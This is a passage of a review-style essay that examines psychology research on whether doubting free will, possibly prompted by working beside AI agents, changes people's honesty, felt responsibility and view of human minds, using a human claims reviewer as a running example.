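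Crone and Levy (2018), in *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?*, tested whether people who believe in free will are more generous and honest, using four online studies with 921 Americans in total. To measure generosity, they let people divide money between themselves and a charity. To measure cheating, they asked people in three of the studies to roll a die in private, then told them which numbers paid the most and asked what they had rolled. The researchers could not tell whether any one person had lied, but because each number on a fair die is equally likely, they could check whether a group reported the best-paying numbers more often than chance would predict.

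Crone and Levy found that people who believed more strongly in free will were neither more generous nor more honest. They measured belief in free will with two questionnaires. The correlations were −.06 and −.05 with generosity, and −.03 and −.05 with cheating. None of the four was significant.

The null result is more informative because the same measures did detect another relationship. Crone and Levy also asked people how central traits such as being caring and fair were to who they are. Those who rated the traits as more central were more generous (*r* = .17) and cheated less (*r* = −.16), even though the test of cheating was a single die roll, which is a crude measure of honesty.

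The studies also found that people who believed in dualism cheated slightly less (*r* = −.13), which resembles the link between dualism and helping in Genschow's 2023 study. But Crone and Levy tested many relationships, and dualism was unrelated to generosity, so the link with cheating could be due to chance.

As with the earlier correlation between belief and helping, believers and doubters may differ in other ways, and here those differences could hide a harmful effect of the doubt itself. Still, the results count against the simple expectation that people behave worse if they have long doubted free will.

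Crone and Levy point out that if doubt about free will works by giving people an excuse, it should have the most influence when somebody may ask for one. Nobody could question the die rolls in their studies, so participants had no need to justify them. A reviewer who expects an audit does have to justify her decisions. The studies leave open whether such doubt would affect her more, although an auditor seems unlikely to accept determinism as an excuse for not reading a file.

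### Pooling 145 experiments

By 2019 researchers had run many more experiments on doubting free will than they had published. Oliver Genschow, Emiel Cracco and their co-authors, including Schooler, collected as many as they could for a meta-analysis (2022), which combines the results of separate studies into an overall estimate. They searched databases, wrote to researchers and asked on mailing lists for unpublished data, and found 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished.

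In the meta-analysis, the manipulations on average lowered belief in free will (*g* = −0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to −0.22) and raised belief in determinism (*g* = 0.17, from 0.09 to 0.24). Published experiments reported a larger drop in belief in free will than unpublished ones (−0.51 against −0.23), but the drop remained significant in the unpublished ones alone. Selective publication alone is therefore unlikely to explain the change in belief.

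The effect varied widely around this average, depending on the method. Reading a text alone lowered belief in free will by only 0.18, while combining a text with statements lowered it by 0.79. Part of that gap arises because every experiment that combined the two used a comparison group that had read material in favour of free will, which tends to raise belief. Across all methods, the difference was 0.42 with a comparison group of that kind and 0.18 with a neutral one. The smaller figure better estimates the effect of material against free will on someone who would otherwise have read nothing on the subject. People's beliefs also changed more when they had to summarise or rewrite the material straight after reading it.

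The manipulations lowered belief in dualism at least as much as belief in free will, and they raised belief in fate. If a manipulation did change conduct, researchers would still have to work out which of these beliefs caused the change.

The drop was also larger when researchers measured it sooner. It was 0.38 in experiments that asked about free will straight after the manipulation, and 0.21 in those that asked after the main task. The simplest explanation is that the effect wears off within a single session, perhaps because the text brings an idea to mind for a while without changing what people think. If so, some experiments may have measured conduct after much of the doubt had gone. But this comparison is between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways, and few of them followed the same people over time.

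The meta-analysis next examined whether conduct changes, but only a few outcomes had enough experiments for a separate estimate. The broadest category, antisocial behaviour, covered cheating, aggression, prejudice, victim-blaming and unwillingness to help. In the table, a positive figure means that people who received material arguing against free will showed more of the behaviour.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval | Published only | Unpublished only |
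|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Punishment of others | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | −0.23 | −0.10 |

Before any correction, only the effect on antisocial behaviour was significant. In every row, the effect was larger in published experiments than in unpublished ones, but there were too few experiments to be sure of most of these differences.

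Genschow and his co-authors found that experiments on antisocial behaviour did not show a larger average effect when they had significantly changed belief in free will. The effect was 0.30 in those experiments, and 0.37 in those that had found no significant change in belief or had not checked. If doubt about free will caused the bad behaviour, the first figure should have been clearly higher. This counts against a common defence of the original results, that the replications could not have changed conduct because they failed to change belief.

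For cheating alone, the same comparison appears to support the defence more strongly, with an average effect of 0.94 where belief changed and 0.02 elsewhere. But three of the four results behind the 0.94 came from Vohs and Schooler's own paper, so the comparison mostly repeats the original finding.

The published experiments in the meta-analysis measured outcomes ranging from gratitude to risk-taking. Genschow and his co-authors list "assigned moral responsibility" as one outcome, but they list no measure of how responsible people themselves felt. The experiments therefore provide evidence on whether doubt about free will changes behavior, but they can't show whether it changes felt responsibility in people whose behavior stays the same.

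### How the correction works

Genschow and his co-authors looked for small-study bias by plotting each result against its standard error, a measure of imprecision that shrinks as the sample grows.

For antisocial behaviour, each rise of 0.1 in the standard error went with an effect about 0.3 standard deviations larger. An experiment with 30 people per group has a standard error of about 0.26, and one with 200 per group has about 0.10. On this trend, the smaller experiment's effect would be nearly half a standard deviation larger, even if both had studied the same thing.

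The correction fits a line through the results and extends it to a standard error of zero, to estimate what an infinitely large experiment would find. Genschow and his co-authors used two versions. PET uses the standard error itself and tends to correct too much when there is a real effect. PEESE uses the square of the standard error and tends to correct too little when there is no effect. Both gave an estimate of 0.00 for antisocial behaviour, cheating, conformity and punishment.

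The line sometimes continues past zero, which would imply that attacks on free will make people behave better. Genschow and his co-authors considered such estimates meaningless and reported them as zero, so these zeros are less exact than they look.

The method also needs enough experiments to estimate the slope of the line reliably. With six conformity experiments, one or two unusual results can change the slope substantially. The researchers warn that their corrections for cheating, conformity and punishment need to be treated with caution for this reason. The estimate for antisocial behaviour draws on more experiments, but their methods varied widely, which also makes the line less reliable.

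Small experiments can also find larger effects for legitimate reasons. A researcher who tests 30 students in person may hold their attention better than one who tests 500 strangers online. In that case, the correction would remove part of a real effect. But the case against the original cheating result doesn't depend on the correction. Zwaan's and Embley's teams found no significant effect in small samples, and the large preregistered replications found none even without correction.

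Researchers sometimes leave work unpublished because it is poor, so including so many unpublished experiments could have lowered the quality of the evidence. Genschow and his co-authors found little sign of this. The unpublished experiments averaged 96 people per group, compared with 85 in the published ones, and more of them used an established questionnaire.

### Why the question is still partly open

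The meta-analysis also included a p-curve, a test that uses only significant results. If none of the effects is real, significant *p*-values should be spread evenly between 0 and .05, because chance produces a value near .01 as often as one near .04. If some effects are real, very low values should be more common. The test can combine very different outcomes, but a positive result means only that at least one of the effects is real.

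Genschow and his co-authors ran a *p*-curve analysis on 49 experiments. The *p*-values were skewed towards the low end just enough to meet the standard for a real effect in at least one experiment. But the curve looked almost flat, and it missed the standard once the lowest value was removed. When the researchers used the second relevant result instead of the first from experiments that reported several, the evidence became stronger and survived the removal of the lowest value. When they kept only experiments in which belief had clearly changed, the evidence disappeared.

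A separate test found that weak experiments on real effects could have produced a curve this flat. The p-curve therefore gave no clear evidence for or against the claim that doubting free will has consequences.

The failed replications do not rule out a small effect. An experiment that finds nothing is strong evidence only against effects it would probably have detected. With about 90 people per group, the average in the meta-analysis, an experiment can reliably detect an effect of about 0.4, and any real effect is likely to be smaller. Genschow and his co-authors point to research showing that attempts to change behaviour typically alter what people do about half as much as what they intend. If the same holds here, a drop of 0.29 in belief would change conduct by about 0.15. An experiment would need roughly 700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that, and the largest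 replication of the cheating study had 491 people.

Other outcomes have been tested less, and one effect, on how people explain the actions of others, has held up better than the effect on cheating. But an effect of 0.15 on conduct, if it exists, would be much smaller than the one that prompted the public warnings.

Another, more ordinary explanation for the null results is that many people may have firm opinions about cheating but no settled opinion about free will, and may not connect the two. Someone who thinks it is wrong to take money she hasn't earned may still think so, whatever she has just read about neurons. A claims reviewer might treat her professional duties the same way.

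The experiments have hardly tested repeated exposure. Nearly all of them gave people one message on one occasion, and Genschow and his co-authors note that repeated messages might have a larger effect. A reviewer who works alongside AI agents for a year would see thousands of examples of a machine doing what she once thought took judgement, but she might stop noticing them after the first week.

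## Whether people treat mechanism as an excuse

Texts against free will lowered people's belief in it slightly, and their conduct did not reliably change. One explanation is that the belief hardly changed either. Most participants read an attack on free will and soon afterwards answered questions about free will, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see. *Implications of the TASI taxonomy for understanding inconsistent effects* (2023) raises the possibility that some of them reported weaker belief for that reason. Later experiments support this. *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will* (2026) tested for changes that outlasted the session in which people read the text, and found no detectable effect when the researchers kept participants from connecting the later questions with that session.

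Giving the expected answer on a questionnaire is unlikely to make anyone cheat. But people who work beside AI agents for years may really come to believe that minds are mechanical, and then it matters whether they would treat that as an excuse.

### When reasons seem to do nothing

Nahmias (2006), in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, argues that most people would not treat determinism as an excuse. On this account, people think they are free as long as their conscious deliberation and decisions help to cause what they do, which is possible even if determinism is true. They are frightened by descriptions in which neurons or genes seem to cause their actions and bypass their conscious thinking. They would therefore treat a mechanical mind as an excuse only when it seemed to involve this kind of bypassing.

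If Nahmias is right, how people describe a mechanism affects whether they treat it as an excuse. An engineer could tell the claims reviewer that the agent compared the invoice date with the start of the policy and found a mismatch, or that a long series of multiplications produced a flag. Both descriptions are true, but the second leaves out the mismatch that caused the flag. If she thought of her own mind in the second way, she would be more likely to feel that her decisions weren't hers.

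Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, tested the account with two descriptions of a deterministic universe. One group read about a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything, including a man's decision to have French fries. The description said that each decision in this universe "has to happen the way that it does", and contrasted it with a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything except human decisions. The other group read about a universe that restarts repeatedly from the same conditions, with each person making the same decisions every time.

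Everyone then rated how much they agreed with seven statements, from 1 to 6. Three were about whether people in that universe could have free will, be fully morally responsible and deserve blame. The other four were about bypassing, for example that what a person wants has no effect on what they do. People who agreed more with the bypassing statements agreed much less with the ones about responsibility (a correlation of −.73). In a mediation analysis, the bypassing answers could account for the difference between the two groups' judgements of responsibility. Murray and Nahmias concluded that people who deny responsibility in a deterministic universe have often misread determinism as bypassing.

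One of the four bypassing statements was that a person has no control over what they do. Agreeing with it comes close to denying responsibility, so some of the correlation may reflect overlap between the questions.

In *The Lesson of Bypassing*, Rose and Nichols raise the more serious problem that people may first decide that nobody in such a universe is responsible, and then infer that thoughts and wishes can't have mattered there. They say that Murray and Nahmias later tested this order on their own data and found that it fitted too. To decide between the two orders, Rose and Nichols had 60 people read about both universes and answer questions about one of them. They then ran a computer search for the causal model that best fitted the answers, and the resulting model put judgements about responsibility first. But with only 60 people and two sets of answers that tend to be so closely correlated,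 chance variation in the sample could have changed which model fitted best.

Rose and Nichols also describe findings that are hard to explain as a simple misreading. When Joshua Knobe asked people to imagine computers in a deterministic universe, they tended to disagree that the computers' programs and data would have no effect on what the computers did. In another study, people accepted that a volcano's eruption would still depend on the physical processes before it. If people confused determinism in general with bypassing, they should have made the same mistake about computers and volcanoes.

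Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, concludes that people have an extreme view of human action. They think a computer would work normally in a deterministic universe, but human agency would break down. Knobe adds that people think a person in such a universe could give in to a craving for ice cream but could not resist it.

A reviewer who watches an agent already accepts that its output depends on the invoice. If she decides that her own mind works the same way, she might conclude that her reading of the invoice matters just as much. She might also conclude, as Knobe's account would suggest, that she lacks something she had always thought set her apart from a computer. In that case, the craving result suggests she would be most tempted to excuse herself when she has to resist approving the last file unread. None of these studies asked people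 to suppose that their own minds worked like a computer, so they don't show which conclusion people would draw.

### People who never accept the story

In an earlier study, Nahmias, Thomas Nadelhoffer and others had people read about a supercomputer that deduces future events from the laws of nature and the current state of everything in the world. Twenty years before a man called Jeremy is born, it deduces that he will rob a bank at a particular time, and he does. Of the readers, 76% said Jeremy acted of his own free will and 83% said he was morally responsible, so most people appeared to be compatibilists.

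Nadelhoffer later came to doubt that conclusion. In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics* (2020), Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues gave 1,296 people one of twelve versions of such stories. Some versions used the supercomputer and others a universe that repeats itself. The main character was a person or a robot, and robbed a bank, saved a child or did nothing in particular. People judged freedom and responsibility, and also rated whether there was at least a slight chance that Jeremy would not do what the computer had predicted. The story rules this out, since the computer is never wrong.

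Many of those who held Jeremy free and responsible still thought he had such a chance. Nadelhoffer and his co-authors use the term "intrusion" for when readers bring their own belief that human choices are open into a story that rules this out. They conclude that intrusion largely explains the seemingly compatibilist answers, so these stories are not reliable evidence that ordinary people are compatibilists.

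A defender of the older studies could reply that some of the test statements are ambiguous, since many compatibilists would also say that Jeremy could have done something else. This reply is less convincing for the statement about a slight chance.

An experiment by Nahmias suggests that people see chance in natural events as well as in human choices. He asked 99 students whether everything would happen the same way again if the universe restarted with the same conditions and laws. Fifty-five said no about a woman's decision to steal a necklace, and 49 said no about a lightning bolt hitting a tree. Only nine thought the lightning would strike again but the human choices might turn out differently.

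If Nahmias is right, a person can fully accept that her mind is a mechanism and still feel responsible, as long as she sees that her reasons make a difference. If Nadelhoffer and his co-authors are right, many people may feel responsible partly because they have never accepted determinism, and a vivid daily example could change that. The failed replications don't show which view is right, because on either one, reading a text for a few minutes would leave most people's conduct unchanged.

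People may also have no consistent view to change. In a comment under Knobe's post, the researcher Sam Murray describes a study in which a fair number of participants agreed both that a person would act a certain way no matter what and that there was a slight chance he would choose not to. Murray thinks most people have no concept of determinism, while Knobe thinks they have conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do.

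The conflict is clearest between people's answers to general questions and their judgments of particular cases. Nadelhoffer and colleagues recount a 2007 experiment in which 84% of people said that nobody in a deterministic universe could be fully morally responsible. Other participants read about a man in the same universe who murders his wife and children to be with his secretary, and 72% of them held him fully responsible. In *For whom does determinism undermine moral responsibility?*, a survey of 5,268 people in twenty countries, participants also tended to hold a wrongdoer responsible even if he was not the ultimate source of his action.

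This could explain why belief in free will might fall while conduct stays the same. The questionnaires measure beliefs about people in general, but a reviewer decides about a specific claimant, invoice and payment.

### Other people's actions

The best-supported effect of doubting free will is that people give less weight to character when they explain what others do. When a driver cuts in, for example, they are less inclined to blame the driver's character rather than circumstances, such as a sick child in the back seat. Genschow, Rigoni and Brass (2017) reported this effect in *Belief in free will affects causal attributions when judging others' behavior*, and Holzmeister and others (2024) replicated it in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*.

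People who believe less in free will tend to want less punishment. Shariff and colleagues found this among Americans, and *Free Will Belief Predicts Individual and Societal Punitiveness Across 44 Countries*, a survey of 8,917 people, extended the finding to everyday wrongs such as lying. Countries where people believed more strongly in free will on average also had higher incarceration rates and more support for the death penalty. These are only correlations, and countries differ in many other ways.

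As with the sentencing experiments, none of this shows how people judge themselves.

### Shocks for money

Two lines of research look at people's own conduct. In *The Influence of (Dis)belief in Free Will on Immoral Behavior*, Caspar, Vuillaume and colleagues (2017) gave people a chance to hurt someone for money. The study had only 40 participants, half of whom had read Crick's attack on free will and half his neutral passage. On each of 60 trials, one member of a pair could press a key that gave the other a painful electric shock and earned the presser €0.05, or a key that did neither. The pair later swapped roles.

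The researchers expected people who read the argument against free will to give more shocks. These readers gave fewer, an average of 30.90 compared with 41.45 in the control group, so doubt about free will seemed, if anything, to make people kinder.

The evidence for this is weak. The difference was significant only among women, with ten in each group. Caspar and colleagues report an effect size of 6.55 for the women, but their test statistic implies about 2.9, and even that is implausibly large for a few minutes' reading. People who had received more shocks also gave more back, so the results within each pair weren't independent. According to Caspar and colleagues, the effect was similar among those who had gone first, but that comparison has only about ten people in each group. They measured belief in free will several days before the reading and report no measure of it afterwards, so it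 is unclear whether the passage changed what anyone believed.

The experiment also lets us compare doubting free will with losing control. In a second round, the experimenter told participants which key to press on each trial. Participants estimated the delay between each key press and a tone, a measure of temporal binding. The average estimate rose from 443 milliseconds when people chose freely to 494 when they followed orders, a sign of a weaker sense of agency. The text attacking free will had no detectable effect on these estimates. Earlier studies had found weaker binding after such texts, but there the key press only produced a tone and hurt nobody. With so few people, Caspar and colleagues could have missed a small effect of the text, but taking away people's choice had a clear effect in the same sample.

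### Belief in a soul

The second line of research compares how belief in free will and belief in dualism relate to helping. A mechanistic view of mind contradicts dualism. Genschow (2023), in *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will*, measured people's existing beliefs and their willingness to help. In the first study, people rated how likely they were to help in ten imagined situations. In the second, they said how many hours they would volunteer for psychology studies. The table gives the correlation of each belief with helping.

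| Study | People | Free will | Dualism | Determinism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 355 | .13 | .26 | −.05 |
| 2 | 359 | .07 | .12 | −.03 |
| 3 | 253 | .09 | .22 | .20 |
| 4 | 251 | .01 | .04 | −.12 |
| 5 | 249 | .39 | .58 | .61 |

In every study, dualism correlated more strongly with helping than belief in free will did. In the first study, when Genschow put all three beliefs and people's mood into one model, only dualism still predicted helping.

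The later results are hard to interpret. In the fourth study, neither belief correlated significantly with helping, and in the fifth, helping correlated most strongly with determinism. In the last three studies, people who agreed with statements for free will also tended to agree with statements for determinism (correlations of .47 to .60, compared with .13 and .16 in the first two). Some may have agreed with whatever they read. This problem affects the first two studies less, and in those studies the link between dualism and helping is weak.

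Dualism also correlates with religion (.64 in the fourth study, the only one of the five that measured both). Religious people may help more because of their upbringing or community, and a reviewer who stopped believing in a soul after a year of working with software would not lose those at the same time.

### Less shame, or less responsibility?

A recent experiment asked people how responsible they felt for something they had done themselves, which the earlier experiments on cheating and helping did not. *Accepting free will doesn’t exist may make us less hateful and ashamed* (Rationale, 2026), an article by one of the researchers, describes this experiment, a second one about being hurt by someone else, and the 44-country survey. The survey appeared in the *British Journal of Social Psychology*, and the two experiments were published separately.

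In one experiment, 260 people wrote about a time when they had hurt someone, then read arguments for or against free will. Those who read the arguments against it were more forgiving of themselves. The University of Melbourne's summary of the experiment, *Memory, learning, personality and beliefs*, reports an effect size of 0.36 (*p* = .004) and says the same group felt less shame. In the other experiment, 262 people wrote about a time when someone had hurt them. Those who read the arguments against free will felt less hatred towards that person and were more forgiving.

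Rationale reports that people's sense of accountability stayed intact in both experiments. Participants still agreed that they, or the person who had hurt them, were responsible and at fault, and that people should try to avoid causing harm. In the first experiment, these answers come closer to felt responsibility than to accountability, because no outside audience was going to question participants about what they had done. That experiment is therefore the most direct test so far of the third step in the feared chain. Its results did not support that step, since participants felt less bad about what they had done but still held themselves responsible for it.

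The comparison group read arguments in favour of free will, which may have made people feel worse and so explain part of the difference in shame. The finding that responsibility "stayed intact" is also uncertain, because a study with 260 people in two groups could easily have missed a drop of 0.2 standard deviations in felt responsibility. The results may also not carry over to reviewers, who have to feel responsible before anything has gone wrong, whereas someone who remembers hurting a friend has often settled long ago whose fault it was.

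It is also unclear whether less shame is good or bad for oversight. If the reviewer finds that she wrongly rejected a claim last month, feeling less ashamed may spare her self-punishment and make it easier to tell her manager, reopen the file and pay the claimant. But she may also forgive herself so quickly that she doesn't ask how she missed the document. Rationale acknowledges the concern that too much self-forgiveness can reduce people's motivation to change. The Melbourne experiments measured what people felt and thought about a mistake, but to find out which outcome is more likely, researchers would have to measure what people do to repair it and whether they repeat it.

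### What to expect of someone who sees her own mind as a mechanism

Suppose the reviewer becomes convinced, after a year of working beside an agent, that her own judgement is computation too. She would probably agree less with general statements about free will. She would probably also attribute a padded invoice more to the claimant's circumstances than to his character, since studies have replicated that effect. This could make her more lenient towards claimants, which is a different problem from carelessness about her own duties.

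After a mistake of her own, she would probably feel less ashamed but still call it her fault, though this prediction is less certain because it rests on one experiment. There is no good reason to expect her to become dishonest or cruel, and the one experiment on shocks is weak evidence against it.

The risk is greater if she has wrongly concluded from the mechanism that what she reads and thinks makes no difference to her decision. A colleague could correct this by using a past file to show her that a different invoice date would have led her to decide differently. The example would do less for a reviewer who never doubted that the date mattered, but who has always felt responsible because she thought her choices were open in a way that no machine's could be. She would have to decide whether a choice can be hers even if the past had already settled it, and nobody has followed people through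 that change of mind to see how they work afterwards.

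## Whether AI changes how people see human minds, 2023 to 2026

The reviewer would change her mind in that way only if working beside an agent persuaded her that her own judgement is mechanical. In the first two steps of the feared chain, capable AI is supposed to do this by making the mechanistic view of mind vivid, which in turn lowers belief in free will. Most recent experiments on how contact with AI affects people's view of humans measured something close to these two steps, but one set measured belief in free will directly.

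### Job applicants and AI recruiters

Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, compared an AI recruiter with a human one by having people apply for a job at an invented company. In the pilot, 128 Italians only imagined the process. Half imagined an interview with a human resources manager. The others imagined sending in a video of themselves for an AI agent to analyse along with their CV. Everyone then read that they hadn't got the job and rated, from 1 to 7, eight statements such as "I have free will" and "I actively choose what to do among the options I have".

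Study 1 used the same scenarios, but half the participants read that they had got the job. The outcome made no significant difference to their belief in free will. In Study 2, participants had a real online chat of about 40 minutes. A commercial recruiting chatbot questioned one group, and a research assistant questioned the other using the same script. Everyone then learned that they had failed.

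| Study | People | Interview | Belief in free will, AI recruiter | Belief in free will, human recruiter | Difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 128 | Imagined | 4.88 | 5.51 | 0.56 |
| Study 1 | 225 | Imagined | 5.12 | 5.41 | 0.31 |
| Study 2 | 218 | Real chat | 4.60 | 5.31 | 0.57 |

All three differences are significant, and the effect sizes, calculated here from the averages and standard deviations, are surprisingly large. In laboratory studies, material that argued against free will lowered belief in it by 0.29 on average, and a chat with a recruiting bot seems unlikely to have twice that effect. Some participants may have thought the statements were about the interview they had just had. An applicant who hesitated to agree that she actively chooses may have meant only that the recruiter gave her few choices.

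The groups in the pilot and Study 1 also differed in more than the kind of recruiter. One group imagined a conversation and the other imagined uploading a video, which gives an applicant no chance to respond to anyone. Study 2 removed this difference, so it is the best of the three. However, the researchers excluded 62 of the 281 people who completed it for failing checks on whether they had noticed which kind of interview they were in. If these exclusions removed different sorts of people from each group, the groups may no longer have been comparable.

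Gabbiadini and colleagues explain the drop through two other changes. They argue that an AI recruiter lowers people's self-efficacy, their belief that they can do what a situation requires, and that this leads to self-objectification, seeing oneself as an object or a tool. They measured self-objectification by asking people how much they could experience 18 mental states during the interview, such as reasoning, desire and fear. Lower scores mean more self-objectification.

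In the pilot, the AI group averaged 5.11 on this scale and the human group 4.72, which would mean that people with the AI recruiter felt less like objects, but the text says they felt more so. The paper's regression results suggest that the two averages are swapped. In the regressions, the AI group is 0.06 points lower directly and another 0.33 lower through self-efficacy (0.51 × 0.64), for a total of 0.39. The printed averages differ by the same amount in the opposite direction. In Study 2, the averages match the text (3.70 with the AI recruiter and 4.39 with the human). In Study 1, the difference was not significant, so this part of the explanation has less consistent support than the abstract suggests.

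In Study 2, self-efficacy and self-objectification could account for about half of the difference in belief. The paper lists this half, 0.30 points, as the total effect, but its results also include a direct effect of 0.31. Like the mediation analysis in the first cheating experiment, this one doesn't show which change came first. People answered all the questions in the same session, and those with higher self-efficacy tended to believe more in free will (correlations of .51 to .71).

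If the explanation is right, it supports the direct route better than the feared chain. One of the self-efficacy statements was "I would be in control of the events", so belief in free will may have fallen because people felt they had lost control. There is also little sign that the chatbot made people think of their own minds as machines. In Study 2, people who had talked to it saw AI as a greater threat to jobs and safety (4.34 against 3.93 out of 7), but not as a significantly greater threat to human identity (3.71 against 3.43).

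The participants were also in a very different position from an overseer. Like insurance claimants, they gave information about themselves and waited for an AI or a person to judge them. None of the studies included a recruiter who read the chatbot's assessment and decided whom to hire, which would be the role equivalent to an overseer's. A reviewer might feel more like the applicants if her employer also used AI to score her own speed and accuracy.

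### Humanlike machines and "mechanical" people

Kim and McGill (*AI-induced dehumanization*, 2024) tested whether humanlike machines make other people seem less human. They argue that when a machine appears to have feelings, people begin to group it with humans, which makes the machine seem more human and people seem a little more like machines.

In one study, 280 people read an article about AI. One version described its emotional abilities as astonishing, and the other stressed that it can't really feel anything. The readers then rated AI agents and a random stranger on a scale from 0, an object with no intelligence, to 100, a mature human being. Those who read the first version rated AI higher (41 versus 27) and the stranger lower (78 versus 83) than those who read the second.

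The gap narrowed mostly because readers thought more highly of the machine. This matters for the first step of the chain because people may see AI and humans as more alike without thinking less of humans. They may conclude that some machines now have minds and still believe that they themselves make real choices. The study also had no neutral article, so the enthusiastic version may not have lowered the stranger's rating. The sceptical version may instead have raised it by reminding readers that people have feelings.

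The two groups also behaved differently. Everyone read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and then chose the gift card they would want if they won a draw. Among those who had read the enthusiastic article, 65% chose Amazon over Costco, compared with 52% of the others. In another study, some people read about a virtual assistant that could adapt to customers' emotions, and others read about one that summarised customers' details. In the first group, 37% donated a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of customer service staff, compared with 50% in the second.

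Superhuman abilities could reverse the effect. Kim and McGill showed 451 people a video of a humanoid robot either dancing or doing parkour. In an earlier test, people had attributed more of a mind to the robot when it danced. Participants then rated people in general on a scale where higher scores mean fewer human qualities. Those who saw the robot dance gave higher scores than those who saw it do parkour (3.32 against 2.99 out of 7). But when the robot was also described as able to see infrared and X-rays, those who saw it dance gave lower scores (2.83 against 3.16). The researchers think that such abilities made the robot seem so different that people noticed what humans have in common. Adding superhuman vision made no significant difference for the parkour robot.

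The effect also depends on what the AI can do. In a study of 651 people, a program that offered therapy and responded to emotions made people in general seem less human than a simple survey tool did (3.12 against 2.86). A program that made complex medical diagnoses had no significant effect (2.92). An agent that compares invoices with policies is more like the diagnosis program and works faster than any reviewer, so it seems unlikely to make people look less human, although a chatbot that comforts bereaved claimants might.

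Even where the effect appears, it differs from a mechanistic view of mind. One item on the scale describes a person as "mechanical and cold, like a robot", which is a judgement about warmth. Someone can believe that neurons produce every thought without finding colleagues any less warm. Seeing a colleague as cold also needn't stop someone from holding him fully responsible for what he does. The participants were rating other people, and Kim and McGill leave open whether the effect would extend to how people see themselves, since people may be more motivated to defend their own humanity than a stranger's.

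### What people call essential to being human

People may also respond to capable AI by changing their idea of what makes humans special. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published four experiments on this in 2023, with nearly 5,000 participants, and summarised them for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Some participants read about advances in AI, while others read about an unrelated subject, such as trees, or read nothing. All of them then rated how essential various traits are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that people think AI lacks, such as having beliefs or a personality, but did not give lower ratings to traits that people think AI shares, such as logic and memory.

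*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) did find a drop for some shared traits. Its three experiments, with 920 people in China, studied agency, meaning the capacity to think, plan and act rather than the feeling of causing an action. In the first experiment, one group read that systems such as ChatGPT have a remarkable level of agency, a second read that robots such as robot vacuum cleaners still have very little, and a third read nothing. Participants then rated seven abilities, including planning and thought, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The averages were 4.65 for the first group, 5.20 for the second and 5.01 for the third.

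The second experiment compared only the first two texts and again found lower ratings after the one about capable AI (4.85 against 5.27). The same participants' ratings of abilities such as having desires and emotions were over 6 in both groups and did not differ significantly.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different scales. Santoro and Monin asked how essential a trait is to being human, while Xu and colleagues asked participants to compare humans with robots. On Xu and colleagues' scale, a participant who decides that planning has become essential to robots moves her answer towards the robot end, even if she thinks planning matters as much to humans as before. After reading about capable AI, the average participant in that study still placed these abilities on the human side of the midpoint.

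More importantly, people can consider an ability less essential to humanity without denying that they have it. A reviewer who sees an agent plan an investigation may decide that compassion, rather than planning, sets people apart. She can still believe that she can plan and that her plans have an effect. The second step of the chain requires her to doubt that she chooses, and neither team asked about that.

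The first step has some support here. In the second experiment by Xu and colleagues, people who had read about capable AI agreed more with statements claiming, for example, that robots are blurring the boundary between humans and machines (5.10 against 4.09 out of 7). But they may partly have been repeating what they had just read. The researchers also interpret the change in what people called essential as a way of protecting human distinctiveness. People who respond this way notice that AI resembles them, then look for a difference that still holds, which would tend to stop the chain before it reached their belief in free will.

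### When AI seems to know what someone will choose

AI could also make a person's mind look mechanical by predicting her decisions. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) studied how people behave when they think AI has predicted their decisions. It used versions of a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's paradox in four studies with 1,305 people.

In the main version, a participant can take both Box A and Box B or only Box B. Box A contains $1. She learns that an AI has already predicted her choice. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that she would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. Her choice can't change the contents, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking Box B alone. But if she believes the AI can foresee her choice, she may expect to find $3 in Box B by taking only that box.

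In Study 2, 42% to 45% of people took only Box B when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 15% when they thought a random generator had set the contents. Neither case involved a working prediction system. Participants received no information about the AI's accuracy, but on average they guessed it would be right about 62% of the time.

That average guess is too low to justify taking only Box B, even for someone who reasons in this way. If the AI is right with probability *p*, that person expects 3*p* dollars from Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − *p*) dollars from both boxes, so Box B alone is better only if *p* is above two thirds. People who took only Box B did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who took both did. Some of those who took only Box B said they had tried to do the opposite of what the AI expected. If they were right that it expected them to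 take both boxes, they would have found Box B empty. So some of the participants whom Naito and Shirado describe as treating AI as an authority on their own behaviour (over 40% of the total) were trying to outwit it.

Participants' beliefs about free will and determinism were not associated with which boxes they took. A person can think that she is predictable without doubting that she chooses. Her friend may predict that she will order the soup because he knows she likes it, but she still orders it because she likes it. Predictions would threaten her sense of responsibility more if she took them to mean that her reasons made no difference, which is the bypassing error.

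Predictions from a human expert also had this effect. In Study 3, 303 people imagined everyday versions of the puzzle, such as deciding whether to turn down a second job interview because the first company might have predicted that they would attend it. They made the choice equivalent to taking only Box B in 26.7% of cases with an AI prediction, 36.6% with a human expert's prediction and 10.6% with no prediction. The human expert's larger effect is hard to explain if AI predictions work by making the mind look like a machine.

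In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) used a working prediction model and expected people to resist its predictions. They reasoned that people like to believe they have free will and may depart from a prediction to preserve that belief. Each of the 754 participants decided how much of 200 points, worth £2, to give to a stranger. The model used details such as age and education to predict whether each person would give at most a quarter of the points, between a quarter and a half, or more than half.

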